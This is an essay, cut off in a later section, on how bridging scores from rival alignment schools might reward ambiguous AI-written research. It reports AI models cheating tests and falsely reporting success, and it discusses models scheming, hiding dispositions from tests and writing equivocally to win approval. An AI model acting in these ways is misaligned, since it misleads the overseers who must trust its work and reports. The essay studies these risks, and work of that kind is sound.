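# Ambiguous AI-written alignment research that rival schools each read as support

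## How research is scored by approval from rival alignment schools

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, including in situations that nobody tested. AI systems now do some of this research. They propose studies, run experiments and write up results, and someone then has to decide which write-ups to believe. Sometimes this can be decided with a benchmark, a fixed test with a numerical score. Otherwise, the decision is left to raters, experts whose judgments of a text count toward its score.

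Raters judge alignment research partly by their own convictions. Alignment researchers divide into schools, groups that share views on what makes AI systems safe and which evidence counts, and one school may admire a text that another finds naive. One way to score work despite these differences is to use a bridging score, which is high only if groups that usually disagree all approve of the text. The idea comes from online deliberation and crowdsourced fact-checking. A developer could use such a score to pick the best of several AI-written drafts, or to train the system that writes them.

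Raters record whether they approve of a text, but not what they took it to mean. If a sentence is ambiguous, rival schools can each read it as confirming their own view. Both then approve and the score is high, even though their dispute is unresolved. No published experiment appears to have trained an AI research writer on approval across alignment schools, so anyone judging how serious this problem is has to reason from similar cases and check how closely each resembles this one.

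### Why a benchmark cannot judge all of it

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ over the result. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to say how they know. Problems arise with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These also lack clear criteria, but people's judgments of the output err in a consistent direction, so asking more people does not help much.

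Alignment research involves many contestable judgments because alignment is so hard to measure. Someone who wants a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Someone who wants a safe model cannot safely deploy it to find out whether it will do harm. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as tests of honesty, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. They must then judge what the results show about alignment, and others can often dispute that judgment. Other sciences have made plenty of bad judgments (most nineteenth-century physicists believed in a luminiferous aether), but later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on the same process, since the correction might arrive only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

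The most relevant argument from Bowkis and colleagues is that training an AI writer on human approval makes approval a weaker sign of correctness. If a developer rewards the AI whenever human judges approve of its research, the mistakes that judges notice become rarer, while those they overlook remain. Even if the total number of errors falls, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones that reviewers miss, and the texts become more convincing. Bowkis and colleagues infer this from how training works and do not measure it in research papers. They do cite behaviour that fits the premise. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. However, people can catch faults of that kind fairly easily. The argument depends on faults that people cannot catch, and the evidence for those is thinner because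 they are hard to detect.

Other writers make a similar distinction. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical research from conceptual research, which concerns what alignment is and how to measure it. He considers conceptual research harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress, and he counts benchmark design as conceptual. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith regards much empirical alignment work as normal science but suspects that some forms of alignment research are unusually hard to evaluate.

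Automation already works well where a benchmark exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery of the user's beliefs and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator tested the model on three to five benchmarks. For each, it calculated how far the method had moved the model from its untrained result towards a perfect one, as a share of the full gap. The agent's score was the geometric mean of those shares, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark at its starting level.

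On all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each. This comparison somewhat favors the automated methods, because the humans could not revise their ideas after a trial and the automated figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones.

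Chen and colleagues explicitly contrast their work with that of Bowkis and colleagues. They use evaluations that people fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgment, to determine whether a remedy works. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the account on Anthropic's site, describes this more boldly as replacing a fallible human with an objective benchmark. That overstates the matter a little, because humans chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers. Chen and colleagues also warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A benchmark can establish that deceptive answers became rarer, but it is still a fuzzy question what this means for a stronger model in situations outside the benchmark. The concluding sentence of a research paper usually addresses that fuzzy question.

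### How experts rate AI-written proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct measurement of such expert judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for safety experiments, three for each of 45 motivating questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

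To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Before the discussions the preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Afterwards the figure was 68%, but only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Across all levels of confidence it was 49%. Talking did not, then, bring the panel as a whole together. It seems to have made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree, since strongly held preferences had matched 59% of the time before anyone talked. (The samples are small: the 68% rests on 58 comparisons.)

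The finished benchmark includes only clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used no proposal more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference in 77% of them. The estimate is indirect because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, Baig and colleagues drew one outside score for each proposal and compared the two. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison. A scoring system in real use would also have to handle doubtful cases, for which the lower figures are the better guide.

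AI graders did worse than people. Nineteen models were tested on predicting the researchers' preferences. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and most of the others scored close to chance. Baig and colleagues think later models could close the gap.

A language model sorted 129 disagreements from their recordings of the discussions by main cause. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%, and different weights on importance, tractability and novelty for another 21%. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found its text confusing. Nearly a quarter of the disagreements therefore concerned what the text meant rather than how good the proposal was. The procedure could reveal only misunderstandings that led to different scores, so it missed any cases where two researchers understood a proposal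 differently but rated it equally.

This evidence applies partly to the bridging case. The raters were working alignment researchers, and an AI system wrote the texts. But the texts were plans, with no results to interpret, and Baig and colleagues did not sort the raters by school. All ten raters came from two organisations, the research centre Constellation and the fellowship programme MATS, and one person supplied the recorded preference for 38 of the 92 pairs.

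### Two schools

Suppose someone does sort the raters by school. Two schools, A and B, are enough to show what can go wrong. Both are simplified, and few actual researchers would fully agree with either.

School A holds that developers can remove bad dispositions step by step through training and testing. They find a fault such as deception, measure it, train against it, and test the model in situations the training did not include. If the improvement persists there, the simplest explanation is that the disposition has weakened, and the next round targets whatever remains. Chen and colleagues use this method, though using it does not commit them to the whole view. School A relies on results like theirs, in which the gains held up on unseen benchmarks, mostly held up in simulated adversarial conversations, and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

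School B holds that training may hide bad dispositions instead. Developers can reward only the behaviour they observe. A model that is no longer inclined to deceive and a model that has learned when deception would be caught will give the same answers on the test and earn the same reward, so the reward is no reason to expect the honest one. B's central worry is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Members of B give little weight to good behaviour on a test that the model may recognise as a test, and they ask for other evidence, such as evidence about what happens inside the model. People who work in A's manner also guard against scheming. When Chen and colleagues moved to larger models, they rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being under evaluation.

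The schools disagree about what a fall in observed bad behaviour shows, and each side's position has a problem. *Is alignment even falsifiable*, a forum post, describes B's problem, which is that if feigned cooperation can explain any cooperative act, perhaps no observation could count against the charge that a model is deceiving its developers. A's problem is that a good test result cannot rule out concealment if concealment would have produced the same result, however often the developers repeat the test.

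Prominent researchers combine elements of both. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seem to him pretty well aligned. Yet he is among those in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* who expect the crucial problem to be overseeing systems smarter than humans. In the same article, his colleague Jan Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. Sorting raters into A and B would therefore be somewhat artificial, and a rater might belong to different schools on different questions.

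### The bridging score

Write pA for the share of raters in school A who approve of a text, and pB for the share in school B. The simplest bridging score is the smaller of the two:

score = min(pA, pB)

Enthusiasm in one school cannot make up for rejection in the other. The deliberation platform Remesh uses this form. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) applied it there with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They aimed for "diverse approval", meaning approval from clusters of people one would normally expect to disagree. They used the score to find promising statements, had a language model distil these into polished ones and put the results to a final vote, in which every statement won at least 84% on each side.

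Polis, another deliberation platform, multiplies the rates instead:

score = pA × pB

The minimum and the product of the two groups' approval rates both penalize one-sided texts, but *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can rank the same texts differently. If 70% of a panel belongs to one group and 30% to the other, and 60% of the whole panel approves of a text, the minimum is highest when each group approves at a rate of 0.6, which gives a product of 0.36. The product rises to about 0.43 if the smaller group approves unanimously and the larger one at a rate of only 0.43. When one alignment school outnumbers the other on a panel, the formula would therefore determine whether a writer scores higher by pleasing both schools equally or by winning over all of the smaller one.

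Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to posts, takes a third route and estimates how much approval a note would get regardless of side. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the model behind it:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i(rater) is how generous a rater is, and the two f terms place rater and note on a line of viewpoints. When rater and note fall on the same side, the product of the f terms is positive and raises the predicted rating. The term i(note) is the appeal that remains after the model accounts for this partisan liking, and X's publication rule uses that number. Nobody has to label the raters, because the model estimates their positions from their votes.

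All three forms depend on how the groups are divided. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, the share that X published fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement along the second line grew. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that some of those notes may simply have been less helpful. Blair and colleagues object on principle to using a single fixed split and propose averaging over many. Every other statement in the vote divides the participants into those who approve of it and those who do not, and a good bridging statement should win approval on both sides of most of these divisions. Nobody seems to have measured how many lines of disagreement run through alignment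 research.

Splitting the raters into groups in more ways would not show whether they approved of the same claim. In Blair and colleagues' formalism, a text's score for a given split depends only on each group's approval rate and relative size. The basic Community Notes model likewise uses only ratings. Two texts with the same pattern of votes therefore receive the same score, even if raters approved of one shared claim in the first text and two incompatible claims in the second.

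### One sentence in four versions

The experiment and all the approval rates in this example are invented. An AI system trains a model not to deceive, tests it before and after, and writes, "Training cut deceptive answers from 40% to 10%, showing what behavioural training can do and where its limits lie."

A rater in school A takes the sentence to mean that training removed three quarters of the problem and that the remaining 10% shows how far this round got. A rater in school B takes it to mean that training can clean up what a model shows on a test but does not reach the underlying disposition. The sentence permits both readings, and each is definite, but they are incompatible because the first implies that most of the deception is gone and the second that most of it is hidden. In each school, eight in ten raters approve.

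The system could have written three other conclusions from the same data. The table sets them beside the first.

| Conclusion drawn from the fall from 40% to 10% | Approval in A | Approval in B | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training showed what it can do and where its limits lie | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Training removed most of the disposition to deceive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
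| Training taught the model to conceal the disposition | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| The test cannot tell removal from concealment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The bridging score works as its designers intended on the two partisan versions. A plain average of the approval rates would give each of them 0.55, close to the 0.6 for the version that reports the test as inconclusive. The bridging score uses the minimum instead, which gives each partisan version 0.2, because each school in effect rejects the overstatement that favors its rival. This addresses part of what Bowkis and colleagues fear, since a panel drawn from one school would have approved half of those overstatements.

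The experiment's result is underdetermined, meaning that the evidence is compatible with two or more explanations, and the fourth version says so. The first version is an equivocal conclusion, meaning that it gains approval from incompatible readings without disclosing them. This distinction is rough and needs a proper test. The first version nevertheless has the highest score in the table, 0.8 against 0.6 for the fourth, and it also ranks above the fourth under the product form. A developer who generated all four drafts and kept the highest-scoring one would therefore keep the first, and using the score as a training reward would make phrases of that type more common. Strategic ambiguity here means ambiguity that persists because it earns reward, whether or not the developer or the AI system intended it.

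The result depends on the 0.6, which reflects an assumption that some raters in each school mark down the open version, perhaps because they think the evidence does settle the matter or because a paper that ends undecided looks weaker to them. If alignment researchers valued candour more than that, and 85% of each school approved of the open version, the same formula would select it over the ambiguous sentence. The arithmetic does not show which assumption is closer to the truth, or whether ambiguous wording wins cross-group votes on the platforms that already use such scores.

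Bland text, such as a remark that the effects of training deserve further study, also offends nobody, because it commits to almost nothing. An ambiguous text instead leaves each rater with a definite and fairly strong claim. A writer could also show school A one text and school B another, but comparing the copies would expose the difference. With an ambiguous text, every rater sees the same words, so a comparison would reveal nothing.

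## Honestly open conclusions and equivocal ones

Experimental data often fit two explanations, so a conclusion that both schools accept may be exactly right. The open version in the running example, which reports the test as inconclusive, is one such conclusion. Any rule against ambiguous wording has to allow such conclusions, and since votes alone cannot identify them, whoever applies the rule has to read the text.

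Three questions sort most cases:

1. Does the text contain each of the competing readings, in words that the people who hold it would accept?
2. Does it include a statement that the data do not separate them?
3. Does it describe an observation that would separate them, and which result would favor which reading?

The sentence about "what behavioural training can do and where its limits lie" fails all three tests. The open version, that the test cannot tell removal from concealment, passes the first two. To pass the third, the author would have to add, for example, that removal becomes more likely if deceptive answers stay near 10% in situations the model takes for real use, and that concealment becomes more likely if they climb back towards 40%. School B might object that a skilled deceiver would also disguise whether it suspected a test. The paper should include this objection too, because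 it means that a rise would be strong evidence of concealment, while a low figure would be much weaker evidence of removal.

The third question matters most, because stock phrases can satisfy the second and partly satisfy the first. An AI writer could learn to end every paper by saying that other interpretations remain possible and more research is needed. Naming a specific observation that would distinguish between two explanations is harder to fake, because raters can ask themselves whether that result would change their minds. Sometimes nobody knows of such an observation. An author who admits this and explains why the obvious experiments fail has been honest, though a writer under pressure for approval might use the same claim as an excuse.

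A conclusion that is only modest doesn't need this treatment. Both schools accept "Deceptive answers fell on this test" and understand it the same way. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*, illustrate the point with the game of Twenty Questions, where "Is it a human?" covers billions of people but has a clear meaning.

They draw their own line between transparent ambiguity, which authors point out, and opaque ambiguity, which authors leave for readers to discover or miss. They accept transparent ambiguity, since early work on a new phenomenon can hardly avoid it and loose concepts may lead different researchers to try different things. They suggest that authors flag it, for example by admitting that a definition "is not without problems" and then explaining the problems. Answering the three questions takes somewhat more, because authors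 must also say what evidence would resolve the matter.

### When the author has missed the second reading

Authors cannot flag an ambiguity they have not noticed. *Explaining ambiguity in scientific language* (Sterner 2022) gives a harmless example. A mammal parasite database's website described its data as coming from wild carnivores, and Sterner could not see why they included no rodents. A colleague explained that "carnivores" here meant the branch of the evolutionary tree called Carnivora, not animals that eat meat. The word probably looked clear to someone who already knew the data.

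An alignment paper could go wrong in the same way. An AI system that learned to write mostly from School A's papers might conclude, "After training, the model knows when not to deceive." In School A, this means that the model has learned to be honest outside games and fiction. Raters in School B take it to mean that the model has learned when it would be caught. Raters in both schools would approve the paper, even though the AI system concealed nothing from them.

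The sentence still fails the test, and it should, because the two groups have approved of incompatible claims. The test is a judgment on the text, not an accusation against the author. But someone else, from School B, has to write down what the sentence means to them before anyone can see that a reading is missing. A careful author would then add the missing reading, even if fewer readers approved of the result.

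### How an unclear claim collects support

Opaque ambiguity becomes especially useful to an author when new data arrive. Frankenhuis and colleagues imagine a researcher who claims that people in neighborhoods with variable resources act more impulsively. The data support this for resources that fluctuate over time, but not for resources that differ from one block to the next. If the researcher now writes as though "variability" had always meant fluctuation over time, the data seem to confirm a precise prediction that the researcher never made. Frankenhuis and colleagues call this post-hoc precision. In theory stretching, the researcher instead reinterprets the claim more broadly to cover results outside its original scope. Both practices make the evidence look stronger than it is, but both are fine if the researcher announces the change.

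The sentence about the limits of training can be narrowed or widened to fit later results. If a later experiment tests the model unexpectedly and finds deception at 38%, the author can point to "where its limits lie". If the figure is 9%, the author can point to "what behavioural training can do". If the same training turns out to reduce flattery as well, that phrase can be read to include it. With a bridging score, however, the author does not have to wait for new data, because raters from rival schools each narrow the claim in their own direction when they first read it.

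An author challenged by a critic may fall back on another, much weaker meaning. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey castle of medieval times. The owner lives in the bailey, which is pleasant but hard to defend. Under attack, the owner retreats to the motte, a dank stone tower that attackers cannot take, and comes out again when they leave. In an argument, the bailey is the exciting claim and the motte is the dull one that nobody can refute.

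The simplest form of the move needs only one ambiguous statement, which Shackel calls a Troll's Truism. He later gave the example "morality is socially constructed" on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. The statement sounds radical until the speaker explains that "morality" here means people's beliefs about right and wrong, which people obviously get partly from others.

The sentence about the limits of training can be defended as saying only that deceptive answers became rarer on one test without disappearing. Each school reads it as a stronger claim that is harder to defend, and if either reading is challenged, the author can say they meant only the weaker claim.

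This differs from the cases Shackel had in mind. In the blog post he argues that a motte and bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of propositions, so critics can fairly object to it even when some adherents defend the motte and others advance the bailey. Schools A and B share only a sentence, not a doctrine. Also, people retreat to the motte when they are challenged, and raters who read a paper once and vote never challenge anyone. Asking the author once, "Do you mean that the disposition is gone?" might reveal more than all of the panel's votes.

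### Six questions for a reviewer

Frankenhuis and colleagues suggest six questions for reviewers to ask about any theory. The first four are whether the author has defined every term, specified how the terms relate, described the assumptions explicitly, and given the theory a formal basis, such as a mathematical model. The other two are whether the author has stated where the theory applies and where it does not, and has kept its assumptions, scope and predictions the same from paper to paper.

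Frankenhuis and colleagues apply the six questions to a hypothesis from a 2016 article by the psychologists Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs, that groups produce better results when their members are individuated than when "their selves blend into the group". The answer to all six is no. The article discusses relay teams, families, universities, corporations, armies and governments, but doesn't make clear whether the hypothesis covers all groups or only those with certain features. "Better results" is fairly clear for a sports team, which can count its wins. But a company might raise its profits while morale falls and staff leave, and a reader can't tell from the hypothesis whether that counts as a better result. Frankenhuis and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can inspire research but is too ambiguous to falsify.

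The equivocal sentence about deception would also do badly, because its author has defined neither "limits" nor the range of models the sentence covers. The question about consistency between papers is particularly relevant to AI writers. Frankenhuis and colleagues single out using one label for different claims in different papers as especially harmful. A system that produces hundreds of papers has many chances to do this, and it is easy to do when writing about AI, where everyday words often double as technical terms.

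The six questions are only a first screen for equivocal conclusions, because they measure clarity. "Training removed most of the disposition to deceive" could come with excellent definitions and still go beyond the evidence. A poor result may just mean that a claim is vague, with no rival readings for anyone to approve. Frankenhuis and colleagues also leave it to future research to test how well the questions work.

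### Why nobody has to intend it

Frankenhuis and colleagues point out that incentives can favor ambiguous theories over precise ones even when every scientist acts in good faith. A researcher may sincerely reject mathematical models as unrealistic without noticing that verbal models are harder to refute.

With an AI writer, the process takes only a few steps. Say that one draft in ten happens to contain an equivocal conclusion. The developer generates eight drafts of each paper and keeps the one with the highest bridging score. At the invented approval rates in the running example, an equivocal draft wins whenever there is one among the eight. The probability of that is

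1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

so equivocal conclusions go from 10% of the drafts to 57% of the papers that the developer keeps. If the developer then trains the system on those papers until its drafts match that proportion, a second round of selection raises the share to 1 − 0.43⁸, or more than 99%. Real ratings are noisy and training would not copy the proportions so neatly, so the rise would be slower. Nevertheless, nobody in this process wants ambiguity, and nobody has to know that it is there.

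The calculation depends on raters marking down the open version. They might do so because of what Frankenhuis and colleagues call RAPPing, short for "rewarding ambiguity and penalizing precision". For example, a grant panel criticizes the sample size in one proposal and passes another that gives no sample size. Clear writing shows reviewers where the weak points are, as when an author admits that a test cannot distinguish removal from concealment.

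The evidence for this is thin. It is mostly researchers' experience and research suggesting that grant reviewers give more weight to negative information than to positive. Frankenhuis and colleagues also cite a study in which machine-learning models, trained on scientists' practice ratings, gave better marks to abstracts that were harder to read, but an abstract can be hard to read without being ambiguous. In their own small payoff model, they assume that ambiguous work is less likely to earn no credit. None of this shows how alignment researchers would rate an openly undecided conclusion.

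### The case for ambiguity

A serious body of work defends ambiguous language. In 1984 the communication scholar Eisenberg argued that clarity is the wrong standard for judging communication in organisations. Their members have conflicting goals, and a message that allowed only one interpretation might divide them. An ambiguous message allows what he calls "unified diversity". Ambiguity also helps an organisation change, because people can gradually reinterpret a goal while its wording stays the same. Eisenberg acknowledged, however, that ambiguity lets speakers deny what they meant and can protect people who already hold power.

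Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe two strands of later research on organisations, one that treats ambiguity as an obstacle to collective action and one that treats it as a resource. They followed a business school for three years while it tried to "internationalize", a goal that the deans associated with teaching abroad and the tenured faculty with research. Pence applies their analysis to biodiversity in *Putting Ambiguity to Work*. Biologists, lawyers, executives and politicians would probably all sign a statement that biodiversity deserves protection, although they could hardly all define the word the same way. When they need to act, they can agree that for now it means saving a particular local species, without having to accept that definition permanently.

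In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) use a similar case from science, the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley, to argue that cooperation does not require consensus. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, worked on evolution and the environment, and he depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands, wealthy patrons and university administrators, who had purposes of their own. They worked together through what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, such as species, habitats and the terrain of California. Each group could adapt these objects to its own needs, but the objects kept enough in common for everyone to recognise them.

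Grinnell's exact rules for collecting and describing specimens are the other half of the explanation, and people often overlook them. Star herself complained in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that later users of the concept had focused on flexible interpretation and neglected the working arrangements around it. Pence doubts that the idea extends easily from physical objects to concepts, although the original article allows boundary objects to be abstract.

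Sterner gives the most careful defence of ambiguity because he sets conditions on it. A word with several meanings is efficient if the context shows which one the author intends. It can also introduce a new meaning, as when biologists began to call a single gene a "living fossil". And it can help people act together if each listener has enough context to choose a "practically adequate, personal interpretation". Without enough context, it causes errors. The sentence "Most of the human genome is not functional" could mean that most of our DNA was never naturally selected for its effects, or that it contributes nothing to how the body works now. Sterner adds that when a speaker is very uncertain, open wording may be accurate.

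*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) makes the newest argument, which is about language models that pick one interpretation of a term with several legitimate ones. A hiring manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant gets a name and never learns that the word could have meant productivity, leadership or fit with the team. Fixing a meaning can also break up a coalition. "We are the 99%" united people with different grievances because it did not specify any. The paper's definition of ambiguity includes vagueness, but the argument applies to rival readings too.

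### Which defences survive a reward

Most of these arguments concern people who keep working together. If a specimen at Berkeley had been useless to the zoologists, they could have complained to the collector and changed the instructions. When a text is used to determine a reward, that use ends once the raters have voted, so there is no later occasion to discover misunderstandings.

This nearly reverses the argument from boundary objects. Star and Griesemer found that people can cooperate without consensus, whereas a developer who uses a bridging score takes joint approval as a sign of consensus. An ambiguous phrase is useful when it helps rival groups work together despite their differences, but misleading when it makes them appear to agree. The idea of a boundary object fits the data in the running example better than the conclusion, because both schools accept the figures, which come from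 a stated procedure, and each can use them in its own way.

Eisenberg's argument holds for some recommendations. Both schools might approve of the sentence "Developers should test for deception before release", School A because testing measures progress and School B because it might expose a schemer. The developer runs the tests either way, so both interpretations are adequate in Sterner's sense. The sentence about the limits of training does not meet that condition, because School A would take it to mean that another round of training might make the model fit for release, while School B would take it to mean that another round might only hide the problem better. Knowing that both schools approved doesn't help a developer decide whether to release the model. Ambiguity is therefore more tolerable in a research agenda than in a finding, but rewarding approval would encourage it in both.

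Uncertainty is a better reason to say that a question is open than to write an equivocal sentence, which leaves none of its readers uncertain. Words with two meanings are efficient when context shows which one is meant, and a detector that penalized all of them would penalize ordinary scientific prose. But the context has to make the meaning clear to both schools, and rival schools bring different background knowledge to the same page. Loose concepts are also useful in early proposals, as long as the author flags them.

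Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument holds up best, and it identifies a risk in designing a remedy. If a developer makes an AI writer choose a single definition of "deception", one school may win the dispute by default. They prefer that systems show several interpretations side by side and indicate where they differ, which is close to what the three questions require. They are also wary of using language models as judges. They cite an experiment in which several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its AI systems and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. An AI grader that applied the three questions would have the same difficulty. If it interpreted "limits" only as School A does, it would find no competing reading and pass the sentence as clear.

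## Formal models of when ambiguity pays

The simplest model of ambiguity in science compares two ways of making a career. Frankenhuis and colleagues imagine one researcher who tests precise hypotheses from clearly specified models, and another whose wording hides how loose the theory is. They use four quantities:

- p is the share of the precise researcher's studies that give useful, repeatable results. Each of these earns one unit of credit and the others earn nothing, so p is also the average credit per study.
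- q is the average credit for an ambiguous study. It lies between 0 and 1, because ambiguous work is worth less than a precise success but more than a precise failure.
- cL is the cost of a low-ambiguity study in time and resources.
- cH is the cost of a high-ambiguity study, which is lower than cL.

Precise work pays better only if

p − cL > q − cH

Suppose that p is 0.5, q is 0.3 and the extra burden of precision is 0.25. Precise work then earns 0.2 more credit on average, but the extra burden outweighs this and leaves the ambiguous researcher ahead by 0.05. A research community could reverse the result by cutting the credit for ambiguous work below 0.25 or the extra burden of precision below 0.2. Frankenhuis and colleagues recommend working on both. They call this a toy model, and they assume its quantities instead of measuring them.

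Effort matters less for an AI writer. A developer who has already run an experiment can generate an open conclusion with about as little effort as an equivocal one, and a bridging score doesn't deduct for effort. That leaves only the comparison between p and q. If approval in the running example counts as credit, the open version gets 0.6 and the equivocal one 0.8, so ambiguity scores higher even when precision takes no extra effort. Making precision easier would therefore not help, and the developer would have to change what raters reward. The model cannot explain why raters would give the equivocal sentence 0.8, because q is an input.

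### Voters who know that a candidate is vague

Election models derive the reward for ambiguity from what voters want. Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, treated an ambiguous platform as a lottery over policies. Suppose policies lie on a line and a voter's ideal is at 1. One candidate promises 0. The other leaves voters thinking that he is equally likely to enact −1 or 1. Both options are on average one unit from the voter's ideal. For a risk-averse voter, a distance of 2 is more than twice as bad as a distance of 1, so he prefers the definite promise, and only a voter who likes risk prefers the lottery.

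This is essentially Shepsle's result. In *Ambiguity in Election Games*, Aragones and Postlewaite (1999) describe his set-up as one where the incumbent has to take a definite position and the challenger an ambiguous one. The challenger can win only if a majority of voters like risk and have preferred positions near that of the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side. In *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, Callander and Wilson (2008) object that real voters seem somewhat risk averse on average. They add that Shepsle showed when voters would prefer an ambiguous candidate, but not that competing candidates would settle on ambiguity.

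Aragones and Postlewaite showed that an ambiguous candidate can win even when voters have no taste for risk. In their example, three equally populous cities compete to become a country's capital. Residents badly want their own city to win and hardly care which of the other two wins otherwise. If one candidate backs city A, the other can win by ruling out A and refusing to choose between B and C. Suppose a resident's first choice is worth 1, the second x and the last 0. To residents of B and C, an even chance of either city is worth at least 0.5, while A is worth at most x. The ambiguous candidate therefore wins whenever x is below 0.5, even if A would beat each of the other cities in a direct vote.

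The two schools also have strong favorites, but a research paper, unlike the undecided candidate, will not make a choice later. Residents of B vote for the candidate because that choice may be B. A rater who sees that "where its limits lie" could mean either removal or concealment has no such reason to approve the paper.

Aragonès and Neeman (1996), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, assume that voters dislike ambiguity and that candidates want it because it leaves them free once they are in office. Each candidate first chooses an ideology I, and then a degree of ambiguity a. The winner may enact anything between I − a and I + a. A candidate's expected payoff is

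(probability of winning) × (k + a²)

where k is the value of winning for its own sake. The candidates know only that the median voter's ideal is somewhere between 0 and 1. If k is above 33/16, or about 2.06, both candidates stand at 1/2 and are perfectly clear. If k is below 4/3, they move apart to −1/4 and 5/4, and a² equals 4.5 − k. Between those values, either outcome can occur. With k at 0.5, for example, a is 2, so the candidate on the left could enact anything from −2.25 to 1.75 and the one on the right anything from −0.75 to 3.25. By standing far apart, they soften the competition over who is clearer, much as two shops at opposite ends of a street can both keep their prices high.

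An AI writer whose whole reward comes from one vote gains nothing from being free to decide later what its paper meant, so this motive for ambiguity is absent. A developer could accidentally create this motive by penalizing papers that new data contradicted while letting the writer explain afterwards what each paper had meant.

Callander and Wilson offer another explanation, which is that voters judge a candidate partly by comparison with the rival. They assume that a gap between two candidates matters more when both are close to the voter's ideal. One formula they suggest for the comparison is

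r / (r + l) − 1/2

where l is the candidate's distance from the voter's ideal and r is the rival's. Take a voter at 0, a rival at 1 and an ambiguous candidate who may enact 0 or 2 with equal probability. The comparison gives the ambiguous candidate 1/2 in the good case and −1/6 in the bad one, so on average it favors that candidate by 1/6. If voters also judge each candidate directly, by squared distance, the ambiguous candidate wins this voter once comparison has more than three times the weight of direct judgment. When context matters enough, both candidates offer ambiguous platforms in equilibrium, and voters end up worse off than if the rules had forced candidates to be clear.

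This could matter for a developer who shows raters two drafts and asks which is better, but it matters less for a bridging score built from separate approval votes. A larger obstacle to applying any of these election models is that their voters know the platform is ambiguous and weigh what it might mean, whereas most raters in the running example see only one reading.

### One speaker, two audiences

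Unlike a candidate, who needs only a majority, a writer judged by a bridging score needs support from both schools. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a situation closer to the writer's. A speaker knows which of two states of the world is true and addresses two listeners, each of whom then chooses between two actions. The talk is "cheap" because making a claim carries no penalty in itself and nobody can verify it. The speaker has no reputation to protect, and the listeners are rational and know the speaker's incentives.

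Let v₁ and v₂ be what the speaker gains in each state when the first listener acts on the truth rather than on the opposite. A negative value means that the speaker would rather deceive that listener. Let w₁ and w₂ be the same for the second listener. In private, the first listener can believe the speaker only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative. In public, the conditions are

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

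A second audience can make a speaker more credible. A politician who wants votes from liberals and conservatives would tell each group in private that he is on its side, so neither should believe him. In public, his incentives to mislead the two groups conflict and may cancel out, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. But a second audience can also make a speaker less frank, as when someone writing a letter of recommendation knows the applicant will read it.

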